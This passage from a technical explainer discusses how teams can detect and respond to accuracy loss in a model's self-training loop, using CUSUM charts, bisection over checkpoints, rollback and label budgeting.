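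Unequal starting probabilities also help when tests are reliable. *BISCEPTER* (2026) uses the history of earlier bugs to choose which software version to test. In the systems it studied, the latest 0.69% of changes introduced half of the bugs, and the method needed about 26% fewer tests than ordinary bisection. In a self-training loop, the audit likelihoods can be used to choose which round to test.

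Large losses are far easier to trace. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) describes a search for changes in unreliable programs that works even when the failure rates are unknown. One example is a machine-learning system whose pass rate on an evaluation falls from 95% to 75%. For a drop that large, bisection would need about 40 labels per test, compared with 1,700 for a small loss at the same reliability.

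Bisection also assumes that every version before the fault is good and every later one is bad. *Time Travel* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. If a model starts losing half a point per round in round 7, its error rate doesn't reach 11.5% until round 9. A test with an 11.5% cutoff would place the onset about two rounds late, even with unlimited labels. Temporary dips in accuracy can cause worse errors, because the search rules out all earlier rounds when it finds one good checkpoint after a recovery. A likelihood search can fit a slope or a dip, but it then needs more data to tell the possibilities apart.

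### Continuing, going back, adding data or stopping

If the confirming audit finds no loss, training can continue with the same baseline and the CUSUM reset to zero. Adding the new labels to the sum instead has almost the same effect. In the example, 95 errors in 950 would lower the sum from 4.28 to about 0.2.

False alarms can still occur after a restart. With an ARL of 340, a false alarm in round 14 of a 40-round run leaves a 7% chance of another in the remaining 26 rounds. If the team acts only on confirmed alarms, it will act on a healthy model about once in 6,800 rounds, so it can use a lower CUSUM threshold.

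A team may also accept a real loss, for example because the model has improved at something else, and then it needs a new baseline. *A CUSUM approach to the detection of copy-number neutral loss of heterozygosity* (2017), which searches for altered stretches of DNA, restarts its chart at the estimated onset of the change and treats the new level as normal. In a self-training loop, doing this after every alarm would allow bio-creep, so the team should also keep a fixed accuracy floor.

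Returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes the loss only if that checkpoint is healthy. In the example, the 90% set starts at round 1, so using its lower end would mean returning to the starting model. Auditing a likely candidate, such as checkpoint 6, is usually more sensible. Repeating the same training could cause the same decline, so the team should also change something, such as the filter or the round length. Lin's larger model did better when each round began from the previous round's best checkpoint, but that rule also stopped rounds early.

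After the model is restored to an earlier checkpoint, the CUSUM restarts and leaves out the audits from the discarded rounds. Its baseline should come from fresh labels for the restored checkpoint. Repeating rounds adds audits, which raises the chance of a false alarm. For example, going back from round 14 to round 6 and continuing to round 40 takes 48 audits instead of 40, which raises that chance from 11% to 13% if the model is healthy throughout.

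The team can also keep the current checkpoint and train it on answers verified by people or a reliable automatic test. The baseline should stay at its old level so the chart can show whether the repair worked. A head start is suitable when restarting the chart after this kind of repair. If the team uses errors found in audits for training, it can't reuse those outputs in later audits.

These choices also draw on the same label budget. A 40-round run with 100 labels per round has 2,600 left after an alarm in round 14. A confirming audit of 950 leaves 1,650, or about 63 for each remaining round, and searching the old checkpoints would leave fewer. If too few labels remain to detect another loss, stopping the run may be the better choice. The team then doesn't need to restart the chart and can spend its remaining labels on a fresh audit of the checkpoint it plans to release.
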